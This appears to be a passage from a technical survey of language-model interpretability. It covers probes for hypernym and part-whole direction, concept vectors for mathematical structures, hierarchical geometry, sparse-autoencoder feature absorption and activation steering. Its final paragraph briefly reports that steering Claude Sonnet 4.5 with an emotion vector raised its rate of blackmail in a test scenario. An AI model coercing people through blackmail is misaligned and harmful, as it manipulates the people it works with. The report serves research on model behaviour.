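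The probe's accuracy also depended on the wording. When Diera and Scherp tested it on the new sentence "A occurs with B", its average accuracy over Llama's layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47. With just the two words, it was 0.55. At the best layer, accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 with the new sentence but fell to 0.74 with just the two words.

### Words from separate sentences

A model that reads both words in one sentence can work out their relation as it reads. Cao and colleagues tested the harder case of whether a probe could find the relation in two vectors that the model computed separately. They used SemCor, a collection of articles in which people have marked each word's WordNet sense, and took pairs of nouns that never appeared in the same sentence. Their bilinear probe learned one matrix for each of six relations and another for unrelated words, and predicted the class with the highest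 score.

No word, in any form, appeared in both the training and the test data. The data also never included a pair in both directions, such as "robin, bird" as a hypernym pair and "bird, robin" as a hyponym pair, so the probe could not memorize reversals. As a control, the researchers trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score. That probe can still exploit how common each relation is, and the subtraction is meant to remove this advantage.

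The researchers report two scores. Relation predictability is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the probe's "hypernym" answers that are right, with recall, the share of actual hypernym pairs that it finds. Directionality is the share of hypernym pairs for which the probe answers "hypernym" in the original order and "hyponym" in the reversed order, and likewise for the other relations. For symmetric relations, the answer should be the same both times. The table gives both scores after subtracting the control, with predictability first:

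| Second word is a … of the first | Llama 3.1 8B | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypernym | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.06 |
| hyponym | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| whole | 0.27 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| part | 0.21 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.04 |
| synonym | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.12 / −0.02 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.10 / −0.04 |
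| antonym | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.12 |

ModernBERT is a recent relative of BERT, and fastText is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. No directionality score is above 0.18, and Cao and colleagues conclude that the models generally capture direction poorly.

The directionality score is easy to misread, however, because it requires the probe to be right twice about each pair. A pair counts only if the probe recognizes it in the original order, so directionality cannot exceed recall before the subtraction. A probe that finds half of the hypernym pairs cannot score above 0.5, even if it never confuses the two directions.

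Before the subtraction, Llama's F1 was 0.49 for hypernyms and 0.46 for hyponyms, and its directionality was 0.25 for both. An F1 of 0.49 is compatible with any recall from about 0.32 to 1. If recall was close to F1, the probe was right about the reversed pair in about half of the cases where it was right about the original. Two independent answers with success rates of 0.49 and 0.46 would both be right in 0.49 × 0.46 = 0.23 of cases, close to the observed 0.25. The low directionality may therefore mean that the probe had trouble recognizing the relation in general, with no added trouble reversing it. The same applies to wholes and parts, where F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.26 would predict a directionality of 0.08, and the observed value was 0.07.

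A more informative score would measure how often the probe gets both directions right, counting only the pairs it labels "hypernym" or "hyponym" in both orders. This would separate mistakes about direction from failures to detect any hierarchical relation.

The data do help with the question about class cues. Cao and colleagues chose at random which order of each pair to keep, so the hypernym and hyponym classes should contain similar words. The two relations were nearly equal in predictability, in the same Llama model for which Diera and Scherp found a large gap after reversal. (Their directionality is also equal, as expected, because both scores measure how often the probe gets the two orders of a pair right.) This fits the explanation that the gap came from the choice of pairs, but the experiments differ too much to settle the matter.

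Cao and colleagues also tested whether the information about direction comes from the words themselves or from their context. They replaced each word's activation with that of the preceding token, which in a left-to-right model contains the context but not the word itself. This lowered Llama's directionality score for hypernyms by 0.17 on average, nearly the whole score. Disrupting the context lowered it by only 0.02. In Llama, then, the probe's ability to detect direction depends almost entirely on the identity of the words. For ModernBERT, the two losses were similar, at 0.06 and 0.08.

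A third test suggests that the probe did not rely on generality alone. The probe trained only on direct hypernyms, such as "robin, bird", and then had to classify indirect ones, such as "robin, animal". If it only ranked words by generality, distant pairs should be easier to classify, because they differ more in generality. Instead, Llama's scores fell as the distance grew, and dropped below the control at nine steps. Distant pairs are less related in meaning, so the probe may have classified them as unrelated.

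The two studies of Llama are compatible. When both words are in one sentence, the model's activations contain enough information for a linear probe to recover the direction in most cases. When the words come from separate sentences, a bilinear probe recovers much less. Llama may compute the direction when it processes the two words together, without storing it in a form that a single matrix can extract from the words' separate vectors. The difference could also come from the choice of layer, since the scores above are for the last layer, while Diera and Scherp found the most information in the middle ones.

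### Parts and wholes

"Is a part of" is also a directed relation, but parts and wholes don't form as neat a ranking as a hierarchy of kinds does. A room is part of a house and has parts of its own. Proietti and Lenci (2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this relation in three ways in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*.

The researchers first asked questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" If the model answered correctly, they asked whether the car is a part of the wheel. A model passed a pair only if it was right both times. A model that always answers yes would get every question in the original order right but fail the reversed ones. On pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 passed 69% when asked questions and 66% when asked to judge statements. Both versions of Llama 2 did much worse. Random answers would pass 25% of the time.

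GPT-4 was better at naming parts than at judging whether one thing is part of another. When Proietti and Lenci asked it to list the parts of various objects, 97.5% of the parts they checked were correct. But when they turned its answers into questions, it passed the test in both orders for only 81% of them, and when they used statements instead, for only 75%. The models tested are now several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much a test in one order can overstate what a model knows.

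The second method compares the probability that the model gives to "The wheel is a part of the car" with the probability of the swapped sentence, instead of asking the model a question. The two Llama 2 models gave the true sentence the higher probability about 75% of the time. With random pairs of objects, such as a zebra and a table, each order got the higher probability about equally often. This control does not rule out that the models favor sentences that put a typical part first, because neither a zebra nor a table is a typical part. Pairing a part with the wrong whole, as in "The wheel is a part of the dog", would test for that.

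For the third method, Proietti and Lenci looked for a single "part of" direction in Llama 2's embeddings. They subtracted the vector for the whole from the vector for the part in each of 1,742 pairs and averaged the results, leaving out the pair under test. They then took the dot product of that average with the tested pair's difference. A positive result means the pair points the same way as the others. This method also uses the difference design, so it can show only a ranking from part to whole.

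The result was positive for 72% of the pairs, which means that more than a quarter pointed the wrong way. Random pairs averaged zero. In a smaller comparison of four kinds of object, the researchers computed a separate direction for each and applied it to all four:

| Pairs tested | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
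| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

The numbers are average dot products. Each direction fits its own kind of object and hardly any other, so Proietti and Lenci conclude that the embeddings contain several specific part-whole relations but no general one.

Even the results for specific relations are uncertain because of lexical leakage. The 51 vehicle pairs share only seven wholes, so the vector for a word like "car" helps determine the direction and also appears in many of the pairs tested. Every pair also subtracts a vehicle, so the average difference points away from vehicles in general, and "banana" minus "car" might score as well as "wheel" minus "car". Testing pairs like "banana" and "car" as a control would show whether the direction has anything to do with parts.

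The lack of a common direction does not rule out a general relation either. In the families that Kim and colleagues studied, a bilinear probe found relations that constant offsets missed. Proietti and Lenci's result also does not cover what the model's middle layers compute, because they used the embedding tables at its start and end.

### Checks for a claim about direction

The simplest safeguard is to choose test pairs on which each shortcut fails:

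| Pair | Is the first a kind of the second? | Shortcut that would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| dog, animal | yes | |
| animal, dog | no | accepting any related pair |
| dog, furniture | no | ranking by generality |
| oak, animal | no | accepting typical hypernyms |

Each word should appear in true and false pairs about equally often, and in both positions. If a probe has to choose between "hypernym" and "hyponym", the two classes should contain the same pairs in opposite orders. Both orders of a pair also need to be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a probe could memorize "dog, animal" in training and use that to classify "animal, dog" in the test.

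Existing studies cover these points unevenly:

| Study | Reverses the pairs? | Test words absent from training? | Main control | Can the method relate the two words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichander and colleagues | no | in one condition | hypernym alone | yes |
| *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* | yes | not required | second phrase alone | yes |
| Diera and Scherp | yes | yes | unrelated pairs | yes, through the model's own processing |
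| Cao and colleagues | yes | yes | random vectors | yes |
| Proietti and Lenci, embeddings | no | no | random pairs | no, ranking only |

A study of direction needs two controls, one with random vectors and one with a word missing from each input. Training a probe on random vectors measures how well it can do using only class frequencies and its own capacity to memorize. The second control is also necessary because a probe on real vectors could beat the first by a wide margin just by recognizing general words. Giving the probe only one of the two words measures how well it can do without comparing them.

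Papers should also report the probe's score for each order alongside the share of pairs it gets right in both. Average accuracy can hide that a probe is nearly perfect in one order and poor in the other, while a joint score can suggest that a probe can't detect direction when it merely misses many pairs. With all three numbers, readers can tell these cases apart.

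## What do distances between concept vectors leave out?

Relation probes need labelled pairs. Most interpretability work on concepts doesn't use such pairs, and researchers usually build one vector per concept and compare the vectors. It is hard to test whether these vectors record the direction of "is a kind of" for everyday concepts, because people disagree about what a text is about and where a category ends. Gangloff therefore used mathematical concepts, because their definitions settle every case. For example, every square is a rectangle, but some rectangles are not squares.

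### A graph of definitions

Gangloff's inclusion graph has 101 mathematical structures, such as square, group and metric space. An arrow leads from one structure to another if anything that satisfies the first definition must also satisfy the second, unless a chain of other arrows already implies this. For example, arrows lead from "square" to "rectangle" and from "rectangle" to "parallelogram", so the graph needs none from "square" to "parallelogram". A structure's ancestors are the structures that can be reached from it by following arrows, and its parents are the ancestors one arrow away. Two structures are unrelated if neither is an ancestor of the other. The distance between two structures is the number of steps on the shortest path between them, whichever way the arrows point, so it is symmetric and leaves out the direction that the arrows give.

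For each concept, Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts. It was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. After a check that each text used its concept, 35 to 90 texts per concept remained. Gangloff then ran these texts through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, averaged each concept's last-token activations, and subtracted the average over all concepts to get the concept vectors.

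To compare concepts c and d, Gangloff measured how strongly the texts about c score on d's vector, as a fraction of how strongly d's own texts score on it:

r(c → d) = (mean score of c's texts on d's vector) / (mean score of d's texts on d's vector)

The ratio is 1 if texts about c score as high on d as texts about d do, and 0 if they score no higher or lower on d than the average text. Texts about squares should score high on "rectangle" because every square is a rectangle, but texts about rectangles are less likely to score high on "square" because not every rectangle is a square.

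This gives two tests, containment and directionality. Containment measures whether a structure scores higher on its ancestors than on unrelated structures at the same distance. For example, "square" and "quadrilateral" are three steps apart, as are the unrelated "triangle" and "parallelogram". The containment score is an AUC over all such comparisons at distances of three or more. Directionality is the share of ancestor pairs in which the ratio from the structure to its ancestor exceeds the ratio in the reverse order. Chance is 0.5 for both.

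### Distance without direction

The vectors reflected distance well. The average ratio was 0.72 to 0.85 from a structure to its parent and 0.52 to 0.59 to an ancestor two steps away. In the 7-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model it fell to 0.42 at three steps and 0.26 at five. Both tests of inclusion, however, gave results close to chance. The table shows them for layer 16, over 97 structures and 520 ancestor pairs, with 95% intervals:

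| Vectors from | Directionality | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.51 (0.39–0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.52 (0.41–0.64) |
| Word statistics | 0.47 (0.38–0.58) | 0.50 (0.39–0.62) |

Across the three layers tested, containment ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 and directionality from 0.54 to 0.59, and every interval included chance. Vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave similar results.

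The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest effect. In R1-Qwen-7B, the average ratio at four steps was 0.34 for ancestors and 0.22 for unrelated structures, and directionality was slightly above 0.5 in every model. But all four models processed the same texts, so their results are not independent. Even at the top of the intervals, the vectors would give the wrong direction for about a third of the ancestor pairs.

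The last row of the table comes from vectors that involve no language model. They record how often each text uses particular words and pairs of neighbouring words, with less weight on common ones, compressed to 512 numbers. These vectors show the same decline with distance. After Gangloff subtracted their predictions from the models' ratios, the remainder no longer fell with distance. Word statistics also identified the texts about a given concept better, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.72 to 0.79 for the models' middle layers. That comparison favours word statistics because they use the whole text, while the models' scores came from an activation at one token. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the models' AUC to between 0.95 and 0.97, still no higher than that of word statistics.

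So the part of the graph that concept vectors do capture may reflect little more than shared vocabulary. Texts about squares and texts about rectangles both mention sides and right angles, which can explain the distance between the two concepts. Vocabulary is less useful for explaining the direction of the relation, because "every square is a rectangle" and "every rectangle is a square" contain the same words.

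### Why an asymmetric ratio found no direction

Cosine's symmetry cannot explain the chance result for directionality, because r(c → d) and r(d → c) can differ. A short derivation shows what decides which is larger. Let v be the vector for c and w the vector for d. Since v is the mean of c's activations after centring, the mean score of c's texts on w is proportional to v · w, and that of d's own texts is proportional to w · w. Therefore

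r(c → d) = (v · w) / |w|²

r(d → c) = (v · w) / |v|²

The numerators are the same. If v · w is positive, the first ratio is larger exactly when v is longer than w. (If it is negative, the order reverses.)

The formula Gangloff used has a slightly different denominator because it scores each of d's texts on a version of w built without that text. Averaging over n texts gives |w|² − s²/n, where s² is the variance of the activations around their mean, summed over all entries. This correction removes the extra length that a mean has when it is computed from a limited sample. The same rule holds with corrected lengths in place of raw ones, as long as the corrected lengths are positive.

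Suppose "rectangle" has the vector (2, 0) and "square" has (2, 1). Their dot product is 4. Dividing it by the squared length of the target vector gives 4/4 = 1 from square to rectangle and 4/5 = 0.8 from rectangle to square. This order is correct because every square is a rectangle, but not every rectangle is a square. If "square" had the vector (1, 1) instead, the ratios would be 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/2 = 1, and the order would be wrong.

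Where the dot products are positive, directionality is therefore the share of pairs in which the more specific structure has the longer vector. Vector length ranks items by a single number each, like the softmax totals and item biases of earlier sections. Such a ranking could have scored 100%, since a hierarchy contains no cycles. This one failed because the length of a centred vector measures how far a concept's texts lie from the average text. That distance depends on generality, but also on subject matter, style and which other concepts are included in the average.

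The vectors may still contain information about direction, because both tests use only dot products and lengths. A bilinear score with an antisymmetric part might find a direction in the same vectors, but no one seems to have tried this. Gangloff did look for constant offsets, using 21 pairs of structures that differ by one requirement. For example, a group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, and a division ring is a ring in which every non-zero element has an inverse. If adding inverses always shifted the vector in the same way, the offset from monoid to group would be parallel to the offset from ring to division ring. The average cosine between offsets for the same requirement was only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.17 for word statistics.

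### Members and near misses

A model may represent a relation that its concept vectors miss. Gangloff checked this with a similar relation, whether a particular object is an instance of a structure. In an abelian group, such as the integers under addition, the order in which one combines two elements makes no difference. S₃, the group of six ways to rearrange three things, is not abelian. "S₃ is an abelian group" is therefore a near miss, because it is false but "S₃ is a group", which names the parent structure, is true.

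A linear probe learned to separate true from false statements of this kind using the activation at the last token. It was tested on each structure after training only on statements about other structures. Its AUC for separating statements about true members from near misses was about 0.85 for R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 for R1-Qwen-32B. The same kind of probe scored 0.20 when it used word counts instead of activations. The probe could not have relied on the object alone, because its AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.43 when Gangloff averaged away the information about the structure.

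Ordinary concept vectors did badly on the same relation. Texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers did, probably because S₃ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so writers discuss whether it is abelian. "The integers are not a field" scored about the same as "the integers are a field". A concept vector measures what a text is about, which may differ from what is true of the object it describes. The two usually match for emotions, because a text about anger is usually also an angry text.

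Gangloff then built two other vectors that are also differences between means. The statement direction averages the last-token activations of statements such as "x is a group" in which x really is one, and subtracts the average for objects that are not. The question direction does the same with questions such as "Is x a group?", but reads the activation at the name of x. The table shows how well each vector separated instances of a structure from other objects in the same field of mathematics:

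| Model and test material | Concept vector | Statement direction | Question direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, texts about the object | 0.48–0.61 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.85–0.89 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, questions | 0.45–0.49 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.87 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, texts about the object | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

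The scores in each column are projections onto a single vector. Only the vector differs between columns, so the failure on membership came from how the researcher built that vector.

The question direction has an advantage, however, because it is built using labels for which objects are instances of the structure, and an ordinary concept vector is not. It also captures something narrower than a relation. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at "S₃" is the same whether the rest of the question is about groups or fields. The direction must therefore detect a property that the model associates with the object itself, such as being commutative. It was also imprecise. On texts about the objects, it reliably separated at most two of six closely matched pairs, such as the integers and S₃ for "abelian group".

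Membership also differs slightly from inclusion. It relates an object, such as the integers, to a structure, such as "ring", while an arrow in the graph joins two structures. Gangloff did not run the containment and directionality tests with question directions, so the claim that a better vector would recover the arrows is inferred from the membership result. The three vectors also differ in their texts, the token where the researcher reads the activation, and what the researcher subtracts. Building a vector for every combination of these choices, as Gangloff proposes, would show which choices matter.

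Other work on middle layers suggests that plain averages lose information about hierarchies. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. A vector for "part of Japan" can be made by averaging the activations for Tokyo, Osaka and other Japanese places. Their alternative estimates a linear map from a child's activation to its parent's activation at a later layer, then inverts the map to turn the parent's activation into a direction in the space of child activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors from the map identified the right parent 75% of the time, compared with 40% for the averages. The tests used hierarchies that were not in the training data, such as Asia and Africa after training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania.

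This experiment does not test the direction of the parent-child relation, because the model could choose only among concepts at the parent's level. A vector can identify Japan as the parent of Tokyo in this test even if nothing in it rules out Tokyo as the parent of Japan.

### Hierarchy as right angles

A well-known theory holds that vectors do reflect hierarchies, through right angles. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies unembedding vectors. A model has one for each token, and the token's score as the next token is the dot product of that vector with the last layer's activation. Adding a vector for "animal" to the activation raises each token's score by the dot product of the added vector and the token's unembedding vector. If the added vector is to mean only "animal", it has to raise the score of every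 animal word equally. Otherwise it would also change how likely "cat" is relative to "dog".

Park and colleagues prove from this requirement that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's. The vector for "bird" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes birds from other animals. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 1) for "rectangle" and "square" have this form, since their difference is (0, 1). By Pythagoras' theorem, the child's vector is longer than the parent's. If the theory held for Gangloff's vectors, the ratio from a structure to any ancestor would be 1, the reverse ratio would be lower, and directionality would be perfect. Cosine would still not show which of the two is the ancestor, because it doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

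The right angles appear only under a suitable inner product (a generalized dot product), and they disappeared with the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues estimate the suitable inner product by whitening, which shifts and rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening leaves the model's predictions unchanged if the activations are transformed to match.

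The test used 593 noun concepts from WordNet. Each concept's vector was computed from all the words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary that fall under that concept, using a variant of Fisher's discriminant. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0 throughout. It was far from 0 when a random concept replaced the parent.

Part of this follows from the word lists alone, because every word under "bird" is also under "animal". Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with a nonsense category. Let the child contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and let the parent contain these plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If the six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the two means are

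child = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

parent = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6)

The dot product of the parent and child vectors is 1/6, which is also the parent's squared length, so the difference between the two vectors is perpendicular to the parent. The child is longer, with a squared length of 1/3, because averaging fewer unrelated vectors gives a longer vector. A directionality test would score this pair as correct even though the categories are meaningless.

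To rule this out, Park and colleagues built each vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's list no longer lay entirely within the parent's. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. The right angles therefore depend on the words' meanings.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost all vectors perpendicular. With the same code, words for joy looked unrelated to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative cosines. Random categories and an untrained model gave similar results. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors perpendicular, and the theorem would hold for any hierarchy, even an arbitrary one. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions and 256,000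 tokens, so this applies only approximately. The objection weakens the evidence from Park and colleagues' plots of individual concepts more than it weakens the 70% test.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) poses a stronger challenge because its model passes the 70% test. The model's only assumption is that two words occur together less often the further apart they are in WordNet, regardless of which is more general. Vectors calculated from this assumption had nearly the same right angles as Gemma's. The pattern can therefore arise in a language model without a special mechanism for hierarchy or any record of its direction. In both studies, the direction comes from the word lists, since the researchers use WordNet to count "robin" towards "animal" but not the reverse.

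Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to 32 of the mathematical structures and found no such right angles. The cosine that should have been 0 was −0.67 to −0.68 for parents and −0.70 for unrelated structures, close to the −0.71 that two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give. If the lengths were equal, the cosine was about 0.08 to 0.10 between a structure and its parent and about 0.02 between unrelated structures, so whitening had also removed most of the similarity.

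Gangloff points out that these concepts have names of several tokens and are defined by texts rather than lists of single words. The lack of nesting probably matters too. Each structure had its own set of texts, and the set for rectangles did not include the texts about squares. Whitening is also harder to justify here, because Park and colleagues' argument for it covers only the last layer and Gangloff used middle layers. Adding every structure's texts to those of its ancestors, and then drawing separate 70% samples, would show how much the nesting matters.

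### When a specific feature replaces a general one

Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features instead of averaging them, but they can still hide the fact that one concept implies another. A researcher could check whether a feature that is active on dogs always comes with one that is active on all animals. However, training can make these two features mutually exclusive because all dogs are animals, and the check would then miss the implication.

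Suppose "animal" contributes (1, 0) to an activation and "dog" adds (0, 1), so that a text about a dog gives (1, 1). An autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total strength of the active features. Two dictionaries reconstruct every text perfectly:

| Dictionary | Features (length 1) | Active on a dog text | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | animal (1, 0), dog (0, 1) | both, at strength 1 | 2 |
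| Merged | animal (1, 0), dog (0.71, 0.71) | dog only, at strength 1.41 | 1.41 |

Texts about other animals incur the same loss with either dictionary, so training favours the merged one. Its "animal" feature activates on cats and horses but not on dogs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this pattern "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the training loss when one feature implies another. In a simulation with four features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the specific feature absorbed the general one.

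Absorption can mislead a researcher about whether one concept includes another. A text about a dog is always about an animal, but in the merged dictionary the "animal" feature is never active when the "dog" feature is. The cosine between the two features is 0.71, which correctly suggests that they are related but doesn't show how.

Chanin and colleagues found the effect in every autoencoder they tested on real language models, including hundreds of public ones. They used spelling because it has definite right answers. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", which activated its own feature instead. The "short" feature's cosine with a linear probe for initial S was only about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as strong on that token, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Removing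 the "short" feature sharply lowered the model's preference for S as the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken out the feature's component along the probe's direction.

The linear probe on the original activations classified "short" correctly, so the model contained the information and the autoencoder had moved it to another feature. Changing the dictionary size or penalty strength did not solve the problem.

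*SAEBench* (2025) has since turned absorption into a standard measure for comparing autoencoders. The measure also counts partial absorption and cases where several specific features share the general one. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the newer measure calculates how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction, without removing features one at a time. Both works illustrate absorption with examples such as "pig implies mammal" and "India implies Asia", but the measure still relies on first letters, so it is less certain how often absorption affects hierarchies of meaning.

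### Comparing whole models

Researchers also use similarities to compare whole models, or layers of the same model. They run the same inputs through both, make a table for each of the similarities between every pair of inputs, and compare the tables. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, uses only half of each table because the other half repeats it, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for neural networks, compares tables of dot products and gives a score from 0 to 1. In both methods, the entry for "dog, animal" is the same as the entry for "animal, dog".

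Direction is not always lost. If two models have a CKA of exactly 1, their vectors are identical apart from a shift, a rotation and a change of scale, so a bilinear probe that finds direction in one has an equivalent in the other. A score just below 1 doesn't guarantee this, because CKA gives most weight to the dimensions along which the vectors vary most. Suppose two models share two uncorrelated entries, each with a variance of 10, and one model has a third entry, with a variance of 1, that records how general each concept is. If this entry is uncorrelated with the others, the CKA is √(200/201), or about 0.998, although only one of the models records generality.

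A high correlation between similarity tables can reveal little about direction. In Gangloff's results, the tables of similarities between concepts had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 from one layer to another, partly because the same texts went into every table. Yet at every layer tested, the same concept vectors were near chance at identifying which concept included the other.

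## Does the direction that detects a concept also produce it?

Researchers usually test a concept vector by steering with it and checking whether the model writes more about the concept. A vector can detect a concept almost perfectly and still fail this test, and some vectors make the model write less about the concept.

### What the later layers use

A probe can use anything in the activations that differs between texts about a concept and other texts. Steering works only through what the later layers do with the activation. Suppose a researcher wants to raise some output score, such as the score of "dog" as the next token. Let g be the gradient of that score, a vector that gives the rate at which the score changes with each entry of the activation. A small push αv then changes the score by about

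α(g · v)

The later layers determine g, while the statistics of the texts determine the direction of a probe or concept vector, so the two need not match.

In a simple example, activations have two entries. Texts about dogs average 3 higher than other texts on the first entry and 0.2 higher on the second, so the concept vector is (3, 0.2). The later layers don't use the first entry, and they add five times the second to the score of "dog". The first entry may be enough to detect dogs, but the direction that raises the score fastest is (0, 1), whose cosine with the concept vector is only about 0.07. Adding a vector of length 1 along (0, 1) raises the score by 5, while adding one of the same length along the concept vector raises it by about 0.33.

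A probe's weights can be worse than the concept vector for producing a concept, because they may include activation entries unrelated to the concept. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second is only the noise. A good probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). The concept itself changes only the first entry, so its vector is (1, 0), and adding the probe's weights to the activation would also change the second entry.

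Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this matters in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using their family of directions between Fisher's discriminant and the difference of means. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means than the best probes did. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact position of the best steering direction was less consistent. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

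In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, the difference of means also steered better than a classifier's weights on all seven behaviours. For self-awareness, 80% of answers showed the behaviour with the difference of means, compared with 36% with the classifier's weights. Part of the gap may be because the classifier's vectors were much shorter. On open-ended questions, the classifier's weights did better for three of the seven behaviours.

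### A narrow window for mathematics

Gangloff also tried to steer models with the mathematical concept vectors, which had not reflected which concept includes another. For twelve parent-child pairs, Gangloff added the parent's vector to the activations of R1-Qwen-7B or R1-Qwen-32B while the model continued a text about the child. In a separate test, the models answered simple questions such as "How many seconds are in a week?" while being steered with one of 53 concept vectors. The intensity is the length of the added vector, in multiples of the median activation length at that layer.

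Gangloff measured the results in two ways. The first, the readout, runs the finished text back through the model without steering and scores it on the concept vector. Activations recorded during generation would score highly whatever the model wrote, because they contain the added vector. In the second, the language model Qwen2.5-72B acts as a judge, comparing steered and unsteered texts and choosing the one that is more about the concept.

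On texts about the child, the parent's readout moved in the direction of the push only within a narrow range of intensities. For the larger model, this range was 0.15 to 0.55. For the smaller one, it was 0.36 to 0.55 when adding the vector and 0.24 to 0.55 when subtracting it. Weaker pushes had almost no effect, and stronger ones made the text incoherent. At 1.3, subtracting the parent's vector raised the parent's readout by 28 to 209 standard deviations, but the readouts of the other concepts rose too, so a large change in the readout can be a sign of incoherent text.

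Even within the window, the text changed little. On prompts unrelated to the concept, Gangloff calibrated the judge by inserting one sentence about the concept that did not name it. This raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations and gave the judge a net preference of 0.33 for the altered text, where 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose that text. Steering raised the readout more, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge's net preference for the steered text was at most 0.01, which suggests that it did not recognize the concept there.

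### Why the push would have to be so large

To explain this, Gangloff estimated a writing vector for each concept. This vector is the direction that most raises the score of the concept's name, averaged over ordinary news texts. If the name has several tokens, the vector is for the first one. The writing vector is a version of the gradient g, scaled to length 1.

Let u be the concept vector, also scaled to length 1, and w the writing vector. Adding αu moves the activation along w by α cos(u, w). To a first approximation, only this movement changes the score of the name. To match a push of size β along w, the concept vector therefore needs an intensity of

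α = β / cos(u, w)

For mathematical concepts, the median cosine was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one, so the push has to be 50 to 100 times as large. For 48 emotions, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09, so the push has to be only 11 to 18 times as large. If a push of 0.03 along the writing vector were enough, an emotion vector would need an intensity of 0.33 to 0.54. A mathematical vector would need 1.5 to 3, far beyond the point where the text becomes incoherent.

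Gangloff checked this by ranking all tokens by how much a push raised their probability. The table gives the median rank of the concept's name, or of its first token, at intensities of 0.36 and 0.55:

| Vector added | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing vector | 1 | 1 |
| Concept vector, emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Concept vector, mathematical concepts named by a common word, such as "ring" | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
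| Concept vector, other mathematical concepts | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Random directions gave median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000. Among mathematical concepts, a larger cosine went with a better rank (correlations of −0.75 and −0.85). Only 15 of the 136 mathematical names are single tokens, so for most of them the first token represents the whole name. But emotions still ranked much better than mathematical concepts when Gangloff compared only single-token names.

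Expressing a concept differs from writing its name, since an angry text need not contain the word "anger". Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead studied how emotion vectors affect the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gangloff, an emotion vector at an intensity of about 0.05 raised the rate of blackmail in one scenario from 22% to 72%. At that intensity, the mathematical vectors did not even change the readout.

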